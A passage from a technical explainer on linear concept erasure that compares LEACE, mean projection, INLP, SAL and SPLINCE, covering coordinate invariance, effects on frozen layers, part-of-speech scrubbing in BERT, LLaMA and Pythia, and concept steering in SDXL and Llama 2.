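Multiplying the objective of one of these problems by a positive number does not change the solution. By the same reasoning, oracle LEACE is optimal in every inner product.

The best edit does not depend on the norm, but its size does. Multiplying all the features by 10 multiplies the squared Euclidean size of the edit by 100. Dividing by the total variance would correct for this uniform scaling, but not for more general coordinate changes. Comparing raw edit sizes across layers or models can therefore be misleading.

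The Mahalanobis edit size of LEACE is invariant, but it always equals the number of dimensions removed, so it gives no further information. The ratio of the sizes of two fixed edits is a more useful invariant when both edits move points only along c, because the factor cᵀMc cancels. On the four points, the original mean projection therefore makes twice as large a change as LEACE in every norm.

### Any whitening matrix gives the same projection

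Whitening is itself a linear reparameterization, and many matrices do it. The requirement is that WΣWᵀ = I. Three common choices are:

- the symmetric matrix Σ^(−1/2)
- PCA whitening, which rotates the data onto their principal axes and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation
- Cholesky whitening, which uses L⁻¹, where L is the lower-triangular matrix with LLᵀ = Σ.

Rearranging the requirement gives WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ for all of them. Now whiten, remove the direction Wc orthogonally and undo the whitening:

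W⁻¹(I − WccᵀWᵀ/(cᵀWᵀWc))W = I − ccᵀWᵀW/(cᵀWᵀWc).

The right side depends on W only through WᵀW, so every whitening matrix W gives the LEACE matrix. Equivalently, any two whitening matrices differ only by a rotation or reflection, which preserves right angles.

For the four-point dataset, symmetric whitening sends the concept direction c = (0, 1) to (−0.45, 0.89), PCA whitening sends it to (0.53, −0.85), and Cholesky whitening sends it to (0, 1). After the whitening is undone, all three methods give the same LEACE output, (X₁, X₁).

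### Orthogonal projections depend on the coordinates

Suppose we change coordinates with A, apply mean projection there and change back. Writing G for AᵀA, the result is

A⁻¹(I − AccᵀAᵀ/(cᵀGc))A = I − ccᵀG/(cᵀGc).

This edit still sends c to zero, so it still guards Z. But its readout is Gc instead of c, so the edit matches the original mean projection only if Gc is a multiple of c. For that to hold for every c, G must be a multiple of the identity, so A must be a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with scaling all coordinates equally. Other changes have no effect for particular concepts, such as rescaling a feature that has zero covariance with Z.

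With a suitable A, the readout Gc can point in any direction that has a positive dot product with c. Running mean projection in different coordinates can therefore produce any projection that removes only c, and running it in whitened coordinates produces LEACE.

For example, let X₁ and X₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, and let Z = X₁ + X₂. Then Σ = I and c = (1, 1), so mean projection and LEACE are initially identical. Doubling the first coordinate changes the variances to 4 and 1, c to (2, 1) and w to (0.5, 1). To change a matrix back to the original coordinates, we halve its first row and double its first column. The table gives the two rows of each matrix.

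| Edit | Fitted on the original data | Fitted after doubling X₁ | The same edit, changed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, −0.4), (−0.4, 0.8) | (0.2, −0.2), (−0.8, 0.8) |
| LEACE | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −1), (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5) |

Changing coordinates, erasing the concept, and changing back gives the same result as erasing in the original coordinates for LEACE, but not for mean projection. The size of mean projection's edit, measured in the original coordinates, rises from 1 to 1.36.

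Rescaling can also help mean projection. Many people standardise features before fitting a model, dividing each by its standard deviation. In the earlier example with variances 1 and 100 and c = (0.5, 0.5), the features were uncorrelated, so standardising them whitens the data. Mean projection then gives the same result as LEACE, and its edit size, measured in the original units, falls from 50.5 to 1.98.

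### The four points in different coordinates

In the four-point dataset, X₂ = X₁ + Z, so replacing the second coordinate with X₂ − X₁ gives the coordinates (X₁, Z). This change is a shear, which slides points parallel to the second axis without rescaling either coordinate. Its matrix A has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1).

The new coordinates are independent with variance 1, so Σ becomes the identity, and both c and w become (0, 1). The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. To return to the original coordinates, we add the first coordinate to the second.

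| Z | (X₁, X₂) | (X₁, X₂ − X₁) | After orthogonal projection | Changed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The last column shows the LEACE edit. Its size is 1 in both coordinate systems, but that is a third of the total variance in the original coordinates and half in the new ones.

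INLP also does better in the new coordinates. Its first probe has weights (0, 1), and removing that direction guards Z in one round. In the original coordinates, INLP needed two rounds and deleted everything, although the two datasets contain the same information.

Jin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their data have the form (S + aN, N), where S and N are independent normal variables and the concept is the sign of S. Setting a = 1 gives the structure of the four points with the coordinates swapped. INLP stops after one round when a = 0, but a shear can raise the number of rounds to two, even though removing one well-chosen direction would always be enough. The result holds for least-squares probes with or without a ridge penalty (a penalty on the squared length of the weights).

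The effect also appeared with probes trained by gradient methods on finite samples. Without a shear, the procedure stopped after one removal in all 20 runs, but with each of five shears it made at least two in every run.

Jin and colleagues were responding partly to a video-model study that counted how many perpendicular probes could be trained before accuracy fell to chance, and treated that count as the number of dimensions a physical variable occupies. The count depends on the coordinates, so it cannot by itself measure the number of dimensions.

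### When a network computes the same function

Suppose an invertible matrix A changes a network's representation from x to Ax. The network still computes the same function if the next layer undoes the change. If that layer multiplied x by a weight matrix B, replacing B with BA⁻¹ is enough, because (BA⁻¹)(Ax) = Bx.

With LEACE inserted before that layer, the new network computes

BA⁻¹ · APA⁻¹ · Ax = BPx,

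the same as the old network with LEACE inserted. Mean projection has no such guarantee. On the four points, suppose the next layer reads only X₂. After mean projection in the original coordinates, it receives 0. In the coordinates (X₁, Z), the equivalent layer adds the two coordinates together, and after mean projection it receives X₁. An experimenter who used mean projection to test what this network relies on could get two different answers from two versions of the same function. With LEACE, the layer receives X₁ in both versions.

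The next step can absorb A⁻¹ only if it is a linear map. If it is a ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero, applying A⁻¹ afterward generally does not undo the change of coordinates. It does so only when A reorders the coordinates, multiplies them by positive numbers, or both.

Normalization layers cause a similar problem. RMSNorm, a common type, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is proportional to its Euclidean length. Unlike a rotation, a shear can change this length.

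In their language-model experiments, Belrose and colleagues erased concepts immediately after normalization, where the next step is linear. Normalization layers usually also multiply each coordinate by a learned number, called a gain. Doubling one gain and halving the weights applied to that coordinate leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the effect of mean projection there.

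Yao and colleagues describe an even larger freedom to change coordinates inside attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words. Attention compares a query vector q with a key vector k through the dot product qᵀk. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix Λ and all keys by Λ⁻ᵀ leaves every dot product unchanged. Angles between keys therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of Λ.

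Many models also rotate queries and keys according to word position. Yao and colleagues show that this limits the allowed coordinate changes to rotating and scaling each pair of coordinates separately, but even these changes can alter the angles between keys.

### Whether Euclidean distance has a meaning of its own

The choice between orthogonal and oblique projection depends partly on whether Euclidean distances between representations are meaningful. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* defends orthogonal projection by assuming that these distances are meaningful.

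Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, argue that a language model's training objective gives no basis for choosing one inner product over another. The model computes word probabilities from the dot products of its final representation λ with each word's unembedding vector γ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing λ by Aλ and every γ by A⁻ᵀγ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it is unchanged too.

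One defence of Euclidean distance is that training returns one particular set of weights, and the geometry of those weights is a fact about the model people actually use. Yao and colleagues accept this but reply that anyone who wants to generalise from such a fact must first show that it is stable across training runs. Training can also favour some coordinates over others, because many developers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

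Euclidean distance clearly matters when it is used by a later step, such as a normalization layer or a search engine that ranks documents by the angle between their embeddings. Without such a step, there is little reason to preserve it.

Park, Choe and Veitch propose a different inner product, called a causal inner product, in which the directions for any two concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Gender and language are two such concepts, because either can change without the other, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine".

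To estimate one, they assume that the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated for a word picked at random from the vocabulary. This gives a family of inner products with d free parameters, from which they pick the simplest, γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. It has the same form as the Mahalanobis inner product, but uses the covariance of unembedding vectors instead of that of representations in a dataset.

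For representations, the matching squared length of a change δ is δᵀCov(γ)δ. This equals the variance of δᵀγ over the vocabulary, so a change counts as large if it raises the scores of some words relative to others. In the language model LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the proposed inner product. Most of the exceptions were pairs of related concepts, such as different verb forms. The theory covers only the final representation, not intermediate layers.

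Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) question how much this geometry reveals. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they argue that the orthogonality results in a follow-up on categories and hierarchies of concepts are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In a longer post on the same work, they show that random, untrained unembedding vectors have the same geometry after whitening.

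In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps transfer concept directions between languages. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the real covariance beat the plain method 50.3% of the time, while whitening with the same variances along random directions beat it 51.0% of the time. This is evidence against using the causal inner product for such transfer, but it does not test whether independent concepts are perpendicular.

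This debate matters less for LEACE, because using the causal inner product to define the norm M gives the same LEACE edit. By contrast, a projection that is orthogonal under the causal inner product generally differs from one that is orthogonal under the Euclidean inner product.

The theorem requires M to be the same at every point. Park, Nief and colleagues propose measuring distance by how much the model's output probabilities change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For small changes, this divergence acts like an inner product that varies from point to point. Errors then count more at some points than at others, and the smallest edit may need a different readout from LEACE's.

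Equivariance alone does not determine Σ either. Jin and colleagues point out that any inner product preserves equivariance, provided it changes correctly with the coordinates, and they describe the covariance as a chosen geometry. The reason to choose Σ is that it gives the smallest edit on the given dataset. A different dataset can have a different Σ and lead to a different edit.

### What breaks the property

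Exact equivariance requires the exact covariance matrix. People often add a multiple of the identity, rI, to Σ because estimates from small samples are noisy. After a reparameterization by A, this gives AΣAᵀ + rI, but equivariance requires AΣAᵀ + rAAᵀ. The two are equal only if A is a rotation or reflection.

With Σ = I and c = (1, 1), adding I to the covariance leaves the readout proportional to (1, 1). Doubling X₁ first and then adding I changes the variances to 5 and 2, which gives weights (0.4, 0.5), or (0.8, 0.5) in the original coordinates. Both edits still guard Z. As r grows, the readout approaches c and the edit approaches mean projection.

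Shrinkage, which averages the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity, has the same effect. Jin and colleagues mention one standard version, oracle approximating shrinkage, as well as raising very small eigenvalues to a minimum. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* uses oracle approximating shrinkage to set the amounts it adds before Cholesky whitening, so its edits are only approximately equivariant.

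Regularized probes cause the same problem for INLP. With a penalty on ‖w‖², doubling a feature reduces the penalty for using it, because the probe then needs only half the weight. Jin and colleagues show that if the penalty and the inner product both change with the coordinates, every round is equivariant and the number of rounds stays the same.

Mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection also makes the erasure depend on the coordinates, because the orthogonal projection does. At some layers of language models, Belrose and colleagues used a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and the SAL matrix, which is an orthogonal projection, to stop the representations from growing. The average still guards Z, since both matrices map C to zero.

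When Σ has no inverse, LEACE uses a pseudoinverse, which relies on Euclidean right angles to separate the directions in which the data vary from those in which they do not. The edit is still equivariant on the data used to fit it, but LEACE can edit a new point outside the span of those data differently in different coordinates.

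## When the choice of projection changes a model's behaviour

Whether the range of the projection matters depends on what the model computes from the edited vector. A linear classifier retrained on the edited vectors without regularization makes exactly the same predictions with LEACE as with mean projection. But the predictions can differ a great deal if the next layer keeps its old weights, as the layers of a language model usually do after an edit.

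### The equal-predictions theorem

Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections P and Q have the same kernel, an unregularized linear model fit to predict a label from PX makes the same predictions as one fit to predict it from QX.

The proof uses an invertible map between the ranges of P and Q. As shown earlier, Q(Px) = Qx and P(Qx) = Px for every x when the kernels match. If y is in the range of P, then P(Qy) = Py = y, so P and Q are inverses of each other between these two ranges.

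Now take any linear model on QX, with weights θ and constant a. Since Qx = Q(Px),

θᵀQx + a = (Qᵀθ)ᵀPx + a.

The weights Qᵀθ therefore give the same score from Px as θ gives from Qx. The same holds with P and Q swapped, so the two edits allow the same set of prediction functions. A loss that depends only on predictions and labels has the same minimum over both, and if a single function attains that minimum, both fits produce that function. The edit's bias term doesn't change this, because the model's own constant term can absorb it.

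On the four points, mean projection gives (X₁, 0) and LEACE gives (X₁, X₁). A regression that predicts X₂ from either one returns X₁.

The condition that a single function attains the minimum can fail. With fewer examples than dimensions, many functions fit the training data equally well. Logistic regression on perfectly separable classes has no minimum, because scaling up the separating weights always lowers the loss. In both cases the result depends on the search method, and most methods favour small weights, so Euclidean length affects the result again.

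For a binary concept, LEACE, SAL with one direction, and mean projection all have the line along c as their kernel, so they tie. With more classes, LEACE and SAL still tie if SAL removes the whole column space of C.

The theorem does not cover INLP, whose kernel is usually much larger. If that kernel contains c, every prediction function available after INLP is also available after LEACE, but some available after LEACE are not available after INLP. A refitted model can then do no better on its training data after INLP than after LEACE. On the four points, one round of INLP leaves X₁ + Z/2 in both coordinates. A regression on these coordinates recovers X₁ with an R² of 0.8, compared with 1 after LEACE. A second round of INLP leaves only a constant.

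### Regularization breaks the tie

The weights θ and Qᵀθ give the same predictions but generally have different lengths. A ridge penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of the weights to the loss, so the penalty generally differs between the two.

Suppose a model predicts X₁ from the edited four-point data, with a ridge penalty equal to the squared length of its weights. To predict βX₁ after mean projection, it needs a weight of β on the first coordinate, which gives a penalty of β². After LEACE, it can put β/2 on each coordinate, which reduces the penalty to β²/2. Minimising the sum of the penalty and the squared error (1 − β)² gives β = 1/2 after mean projection and β = 2/3 after LEACE.

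Both models still predict the sign of X₁ correctly. But with many features, the penalty shrinks some more than others, so it can change which class a classifier predicts. The effect grows with the penalty. For a ridge regression on centred data with a very large penalty r, the weights approach Pc_Y/r, where c_Y is again the covariance of X with the task label Y. The weights are then nearly proportional to each edited feature's covariance with the label, which depends on the range of P. Stopping gradient training early has a similar effect because it also keeps the weights small.

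### A frozen layer after the edit

Let B be the weight matrix of a linear layer that stays as it was. The edit changes the layer's output by B(PX + b − X), and the mean squared size of this change is

E[(PX + b − X)ᵀBᵀB(PX + b − X)].

This is the edit size under the inner product M = BᵀB. M has no inverse if the layer ignores some directions, but the optimality theorem of Belrose and colleagues covers such degenerate inner products too. Therefore, among all affine edits that guard Z, LEACE changes the frozen layer's output least in mean square, whatever the layer's weights are, and fitting it doesn't require knowing B.

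For one concept column, the comparison with mean projection is even simpler. Each edit changes an output uᵀX by uᵀc times its own readout, so the mean squared change is

(uᵀc)² Var(aᵀX).

If uᵀc = 0, neither edit affects that output. Mean projection changes every other output more than LEACE does, always by the ratio of the two edit sizes. For a layer that reads X₂ from the four points, the mean squared change is 2 after mean projection and 1 after LEACE.

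LEACE has a further advantage if the frozen layer is a least-squares fit, because the layer's weights remain optimal after the edit, which is generally not true after mean projection. Let s_Y be the layer's prediction of the task label Y, and let s be the least-squares prediction of the concept Z, as before. After LEACE, the old weights produce s_Y minus its regression on s. Every linear readout of the edited vector has zero covariance with s, and among such readouts this one is closest to s_Y. It is also closest to Y, because the error Y − s_Y is uncorrelated with every linear combination of X.

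This holds only approximately for profession classifiers because they use logistic regression, but the biography experiments are consistent with it. When Holstege and colleagues compared the methods on all 28 professions, refitting the last layer raised accuracy by 3.1 percentage points after SAL and by 0.6 after LEACE.

In the biography experiment, refitting the classifier brought back much of the bias, so keeping the original classifier can be better for fairness. Belrose and colleagues found that, with the original classifier, LEACE reduced the correlation between a profession's true-positive-rate gap and its share of women from 0.867 to 0.392.

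### Why a small change can still cost accuracy

Mean squared change does not reliably predict accuracy when a classifier compares its score with a threshold. Suppose the concept Z and the task label Y are each +1 or −1 with equal probability and agree on 90% of inputs, so their correlation is 0.8. The representation is (Z, Y), and a frozen classifier predicts Y = 1 when the second coordinate exceeds 0.3 and Y = −1 otherwise. Before the edit, the classifier is always right.

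Here c = (1, 0.8) and the concept probe's score is Z, so LEACE subtracts Z times c, which changes the second coordinate from Y to Y − 0.8Z. When Y and Z are both 1, as they are for 45% of inputs, that coordinate falls from 1 to 0.2 and the classifier gets the answer wrong, so accuracy drops to 55%.

Moving the points along c onto the line through (0.8, 1) instead changes the second coordinate to (Y − 0.8Z)/0.36, and the classifier is right every time.

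| Y and Z | Share of inputs | Original second coordinate | After LEACE | After the other projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.56 |
| Y = 1, Z = −1 | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Y = −1, Z = 1 | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | −5 |
| Both −1 | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | −0.56 |

The mean squared change in the second coordinate is 0.64 for LEACE and 1.78 for the other projection. Most of the 1.78 comes from the few inputs that move from 1 to 5 or from −1 to −5. These moves add a lot to the squared error but don't reduce accuracy, because they are away from the threshold.

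A small enough mean squared change limits how many decisions can flip. If every original score is at least a distance m from the threshold, the share of decisions that flip is at most the mean squared change divided by m². In this example m is 0.7 and the bound for LEACE is above 1, so it does not limit the share that can flip.

The lopsided pattern in the table follows from guardedness, which requires the average second coordinate to be the same for both values of Z. Among inputs with Z = 1, nine in ten have Y = 1, so the one in ten with Y = −1 must lie nine times as far from zero to balance them. The choice of range can only stretch or shrink the pattern.

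### SPLINCE and the covariance with a task

The projection in the last column of that table is SPLINCE, short for Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters called it SPLICE in their preprint. It adds one requirement to LEACE's problem:

minimise E‖PX + b − X‖² subject to PC = 0 and PC_Y = C_Y,

where C_Y is the covariance of X with the task labels. The new condition puts every column of C_Y in the range of the projection, so the edit leaves the covariance with the task exactly as it was. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE is the unique edit that meets both conditions with the least distortion.

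With one concept column and one task column, the solution follows from the earlier description of readouts. Points still move along c, by some readout aᵀX with aᵀc = 1. Keeping c_Y unchanged requires aᵀc_Y = 0, which means that the readout must be uncorrelated with s_Y, the least-squares prediction of the task. The permitted readout with the least variance comes from taking s and subtracting its regression on s_Y. Its weights are proportional to

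r = w − w_Y (w_Yᵀc)/(w_Yᵀc_Y),

where w_Y = Σ⁻¹c_Y, and the projection is

P = I − crᵀ/(rᵀc).

For several columns, let D be the part of WC that is perpendicular, after whitening, to the column space of WC_Y. The formula becomes

P = I − C(DᵀD)⁺DᵀW.

Replacing D with WC gives LEACE. The formula works only if the column spaces of C and C_Y share only the zero vector, because an edit cannot both send a nonzero vector to zero and leave it unchanged.

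Because of the extra condition, SPLINCE's edit is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the size of LEACE's, where ρ is the correlation between s and s_Y. When ρ is zero, the two edits are the same. The factor is 1.3 when ρ is 0.5, 2.8 when it is 0.8 and about 50 when it is 0.99.

SPLINCE can be a worse choice than LEACE for a frozen least-squares regression. On the four points, suppose the task is to predict X₂. Then c_Y = (1, 2), and SPLINCE projects onto the line of slope 2, giving (X₁, 2X₁). Its edit size is 2, the same as mean projection's and twice LEACE's. A frozen layer that uses the second coordinate as its prediction has a mean squared error of 2, compared with 1 after LEACE.

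Preserving the covariance does not preserve the information either. SPLINCE has the same kernel as LEACE, so by the equal-predictions theorem it leaves the same linear information about the task. In the example with 90% agreement, both edits reduce the correlation between Y and the second coordinate from 1 to 0.6. SPLINCE restores the covariance to 1 only by scaling up what remains of that coordinate, which raises its variance from 1 to 2.78.

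The stretch can help a frozen classifier, as the table showed, and also a heavily regularized one. With a very large ridge penalty, the new weights approach c_Y/r, where r is now the penalty. The penalty would produce the same weights on the unedited data. The advantage disappears as the penalty shrinks to zero.

Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed the other methods on Bias in Bios, the set of short biographies used in the earlier experiments, and on Winobias, which tests whether a model matches pronouns to occupations by stereotype. Their theorem implies that any improvement in classification over LEACE or full-rank SAL must come from a frozen layer, regularization or how the training ran.

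SPLINCE suits language models because their output layers normally stay frozen. A model can link a word to a gender by definition, as with "queen", or by stereotype, as with "nurse". If the two signals are correlated, erasing the stereotype with LEACE also weakens the factual signal. Holstege and colleagues test SPLINCE on this problem in Llama models, with stereotyped gender as the concept and factual gender as the task.

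### Where BERT uses part of speech

Amnesic probing, which erases a concept from a model's internal representations to see whether the model's predictions get worse, always involves frozen layers. Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT using 18 coarse tags, such as noun and verb, from the English Universal Dependencies dataset. They erased the tags from one layer at a time, ran the remaining layers as usual, and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

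LEACE removed 17 of BERT's 768 dimensions. INLP removed 360, almost half, over 20 rounds of 18 dimensions each, but a linear classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

Erasing part of speech with INLP damaged BERT's word prediction most at layer 6, whereas with LEACE the damage was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. Belrose and colleagues conclude that BERT uses part of speech mainly in layer 11, even though linear probes find the tags most easily in earlier layers.

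The result for INLP is hard to interpret because the random control removed 18 dimensions, which is a fair match for LEACE but not for an edit twenty times as large. Some or all of the peak at layer 6 could come from the number of dimensions removed there.

The LEACE result has another possible explanation. After an edit at layer 3, BERT could use its many remaining nonlinear layers to rebuild the tags from information that a linear probe cannot detect, but after an edit at layer 11 it has almost no layers left to do so. The astronomy model recovered galaxy size this way one attention step after the edit. A weak effect in the early layers therefore does not show that BERT makes no use of part of speech there.

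INLP and LEACE differ here mainly because of the size of their kernels, not because one projection is orthogonal and the other oblique. Mean projection, like LEACE, has a small kernel, and it needed to remove far fewer directions than INLP in the 2025 amnesic probing experiments of Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer.

### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Belrose and colleagues erased the concept at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, to stop the model from rebuilding it. They ruled out INLP for this because its damage would build up from layer to layer until the output was gibberish.

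Fitting all the edits on the original model and then switching them on together may not work, because an edit at one layer changes the data that reach the next. Scrubbing therefore proceeds in order:

1. Run the data up to the first layer and fit the edit there.
2. Apply the edit and pass the edited vectors through that layer.
3. Fit the next edit on the result, and continue to the end of the model.

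The experiment covered three LLaMA models and four Pythia models. A tagging program labelled the parts of speech. The edits acted on the input of each transformer block. They were fitted on about 4.2 million tokens and tested on another 4.2 million.

The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the loss of a predictor that uses token frequencies but ignores context.

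| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
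| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, these losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct next byte was 62% without an edit, 30% after LEACE and 11% after SAL. SAL did more damage than LEACE in all seven models, by 0.6 to 1.5 bits. Belrose and colleagues conclude that SAL harms other useful features, and that anyone who used SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models depend on part of speech.

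A model that has lost only part-of-speech information should still predict at least as well as a baseline that uses token frequencies and ignores context. After SAL, every model did worse than this baseline. Three of the four Pythia models also did worse than it after LEACE, which suggests that LEACE, too, disrupted them in ways that have little to do with part of speech.

It is less clear how much of SAL's extra damage comes from its orthogonal projection, because the SAL runs also had no bias term. SAL projected the uncentred vectors, so it also deleted whatever part of the mean lay in the column space of C. At each layer, this shifts every input by the same amount. A retrained layer could offset the shift with its bias, but these layers were frozen. The shift can be much larger than the effect of the projection itself, as in the earlier four-point example with a mean of (0, 10). The table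 therefore combines the effects of the orthogonal projection and the missing bias term, and only a run of SAL with the mean restored could separate them. The LEACE runs did not use LEACE alone either, since Belrose and colleagues blended it with SAL at some layers to stop the vectors from growing.

Random erasure is a weak control because it removed only as many dimensions as C has independent columns, and in a model with thousands of dimensions, a random subspace that small contains little of the variance or the mean. It had the largest effect on Pythia 160M, which has the fewest dimensions. The control shows that losing a few dimensions is harmless in itself, but not what would happen if the model lost an irrelevant part of the representation as large as the part concept erasure removes.

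### Steering with and without whitening

Steering a generative model also leaves the later layers frozen. The usual way to suppress a concept is mean projection without a bias term. This is the same as LEACE on whitened data, but on other data it is usually not the smallest edit.

Gaintseva and colleagues, who proved that link, also generalise LEACE to replace one concept with another. Their method, MidSteer, requires the edited vectors to have the covariance with a source concept Z₁ that the original vectors had with a target concept Z₂. If c₁ and c₂ are the two covariance columns, the smallest such edit is

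x + (c₂ − c₁) · w₁ᵀ(x − μ)/(w₁ᵀc₁), with w₁ = Σ⁻¹c₁.

The readout is the same as in LEACE, and only the direction of movement differs. Setting c₂ = 0 gives LEACE, while c₂ = −c₁ gives LEACE-Switch, the edit described earlier that moves points twice as far and so reverses the concept.

One set of experiments nearly isolates the effect of whitening by comparing LEACE-Switch with ordinary mean-difference steering at the same strength. But LEACE-Switch also restores the mean, so the comparison has the same confound as the one between LEACE and SAL.

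Gaintseva and colleagues asked the image generator SDXL for pictures of unrelated things and measured how much steering changed them. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) between the steered and unsteered images at strength 2, which is a full reversal. A lower FID means less change.

| Switch | Unrelated prompt | Mean-difference steering | LEACE-Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse to motorcycle | Cow | 42.7 | 25.2 |
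| Horse to motorcycle | Pig | 18.9 | 12.6 |
| Horse to motorcycle | Dog | 28.6 | 20.8 |
| Horse to motorcycle | Legislator | 24.6 | 28.2 |
| Violence to peace | Anger | 72.9 | 52.6 |
| Violence to peace | Sadness | 55.9 | 47.1 |
| Violence to peace | Calm | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| Violence to peace | Nature | 34.8 | 44.3 |

LEACE-Switch disturbed the images less than mean-difference steering in five of the eight rows. Both methods turned horses into motorcycles about equally well, so weaker steering alone does not explain why LEACE-Switch changed images of other animals less. For violence, LEACE-Switch had a weaker effect on the concept but changed pictures of calm and nature more. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantee concerns the average change in the vectors at one layer, not the change in any particular kind of image.

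In language models, the difference appeared mainly at high steering strengths. When Gaintseva and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B from toxicity to helpfulness at strength 5, the average score for staying on unrelated topics fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10 with mean-difference steering, but was 8.47 with LEACE-Switch. LEACE-Switch also left the model less toxic (0.346, compared with 0.380 for mean-difference steering and 0.371 for no steering).

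At moderate strengths, LEACE-Switch's advantage over mean-difference steering can vanish when both methods suppress the target concept about equally. In the switch from horses to motorcycles, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, mean-difference steering at strength 2 reduced the horse score from 9.8 to 2.2, and LEACE-Switch at strength 3 reduced it to 1.9. At these strengths, the two methods' scores for stories and answers about cows, pigs, dogs and legislators differed by at most 0.1. At strength 5, the cow score was 7.9 with mean-difference steering and 9.5 with LEACE-Switch, while the horse scores had barely changed (1.8 and 2.1).

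MidSteer's advantage comes mostly from its choice of direction. LEACE-Switch and mean-difference steering work symmetrically, so they turn motorcycles into horses as well as horses into motorcycles. On SDXL, both methods lowered the motorcycle score on motorcycle prompts from 70.7 to about 53, while MidSteer left it at 70.7.

These experiments also estimate the covariance Σ of the representations from 50,000 general prompts, but the concept columns c from 1,000 prompts about the concepts. This is still sensible for erasure, because the condition Pc = 0 guards the concept on the prompts that define it, and whitening with the general covariance gives the guarding edit that changes the representations of the general prompts least. Someone who mainly wants to protect a model's ordinary behaviour can therefore estimate Σ from ordinary inputs. Gaintseva and colleagues found that MidSteer's results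 on Llama 2 7B changed little beyond about 5,000 general prompts.

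## Where oblique projections fail and orthogonal ones hold up

LEACE's guarantee covers only the average change over one dataset, and it assumes that the dataset's covariance matrix Σ is known exactly. It does not limit the change to a single vector or to new kinds of input, and a poor estimate of Σ can make the edit much larger than necessary. Mean projection usually makes a larger change on average, but it never lengthens a centred vector and does not use Σ.

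### How far an oblique projection can stretch a vector

An orthogonal projection splits a vector into two perpendicular parts and keeps one of them, so the result can't be longer than the original. The two parts of an oblique projection are not perpendicular, and the part it keeps can be the longer side of the triangle. With one concept column, LEACE can lengthen a centred vector by a factor of up to

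‖c‖‖w‖/(cᵀw) = 1/cos θ,

where θ is the angle between c and w. This is the most by which the matrix of the removed part, cwᵀ/(wᵀc), can lengthen a vector. A projection and its complement always share the same maximum, unless one of them is zero.

In the four-point dataset, θ is 45 degrees and the factor is √2. LEACE moves (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which multiplies their distance from the origin by the full √2. It moves the other two points closer to the origin, from a distance of 2.24 to 1.41.

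The earlier limit on θ means that the stretch is at most (κ + 1)/(2√κ). This maximum is about 5 when the largest variance is 100 times the smallest, and about 50 when it is 10,000 times the smallest.

### The scrubbing runs that diverged

In an appendix to *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues report that their early attempts at concept scrubbing sometimes failed because the vectors at particular layers of some models grew until the model's outputs were no longer valid numbers. SAL never caused this, even though it harmed word prediction more on average. They attribute the difference to the stretching described above.

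Stretching explains how single vectors can grow, but not how the fitting data could grow on average. LEACE keeps only the regression residual of each coordinate, whose variance can't exceed the coordinate's own. Summing over the coordinates gives

tr(PΣPᵀ) = tr(Σ) − edit size,

where tr, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total variance. Since LEACE also leaves the mean in place, the mean squared length falls by the same amount.

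The growth must therefore have had another cause. Rounding error is one candidate, because inverting a nearly singular Σ magnifies it. Sampling error is less likely unless the early runs used much less data than the published ones, which had more than 600 tokens per dimension even for the widest model.

The third candidate is a mismatch between the fitting data and later inputs. Suppose X₂ is always 0 in some new data, while X₁ still has variance 1. LEACE maps (X₁, 0) to (X₁, X₁), which doubles the total variance. Mean projection leaves these points unchanged.

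### Mixing LEACE with SAL

Belrose and colleagues solved the problem with a check and a fallback. After computing the LEACE matrix P, they calculate the total variance tr(PΣPᵀ). If it exceeds tr(Σ), they replace P with

αP + (1 − α)Q,

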